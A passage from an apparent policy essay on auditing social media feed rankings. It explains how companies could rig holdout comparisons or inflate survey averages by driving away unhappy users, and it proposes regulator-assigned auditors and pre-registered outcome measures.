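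A company could also rig the comparison. If it stopped retraining the old ranking's models, the holdout group's feed would gradually get worse, making the new ranking look better. *Better Feeds* recommends that the auditor examine both systems for this reason. The auditor should also check who is left to answer the surveys. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 users rate a service 7 out of 10 and the other 100 rate it 2, for an average of 6.5. A new ranking that drove away the unhappy 100 and changed nothing else would raise the average to 7. The retention figures would show the loss, but only if the company published them next to the satisfaction score.

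The audit's findings therefore depend heavily on the auditor, and X's change of auditors suggests that a company shouldn't be free to choose its own. A regulator could assign one from an approved list and have the platform pay. It could also require each company to name its outcomes, vulnerable groups and smallest effect of interest before the year begins, so that nobody could choose the measure of success after seeing which one the feed had passed.
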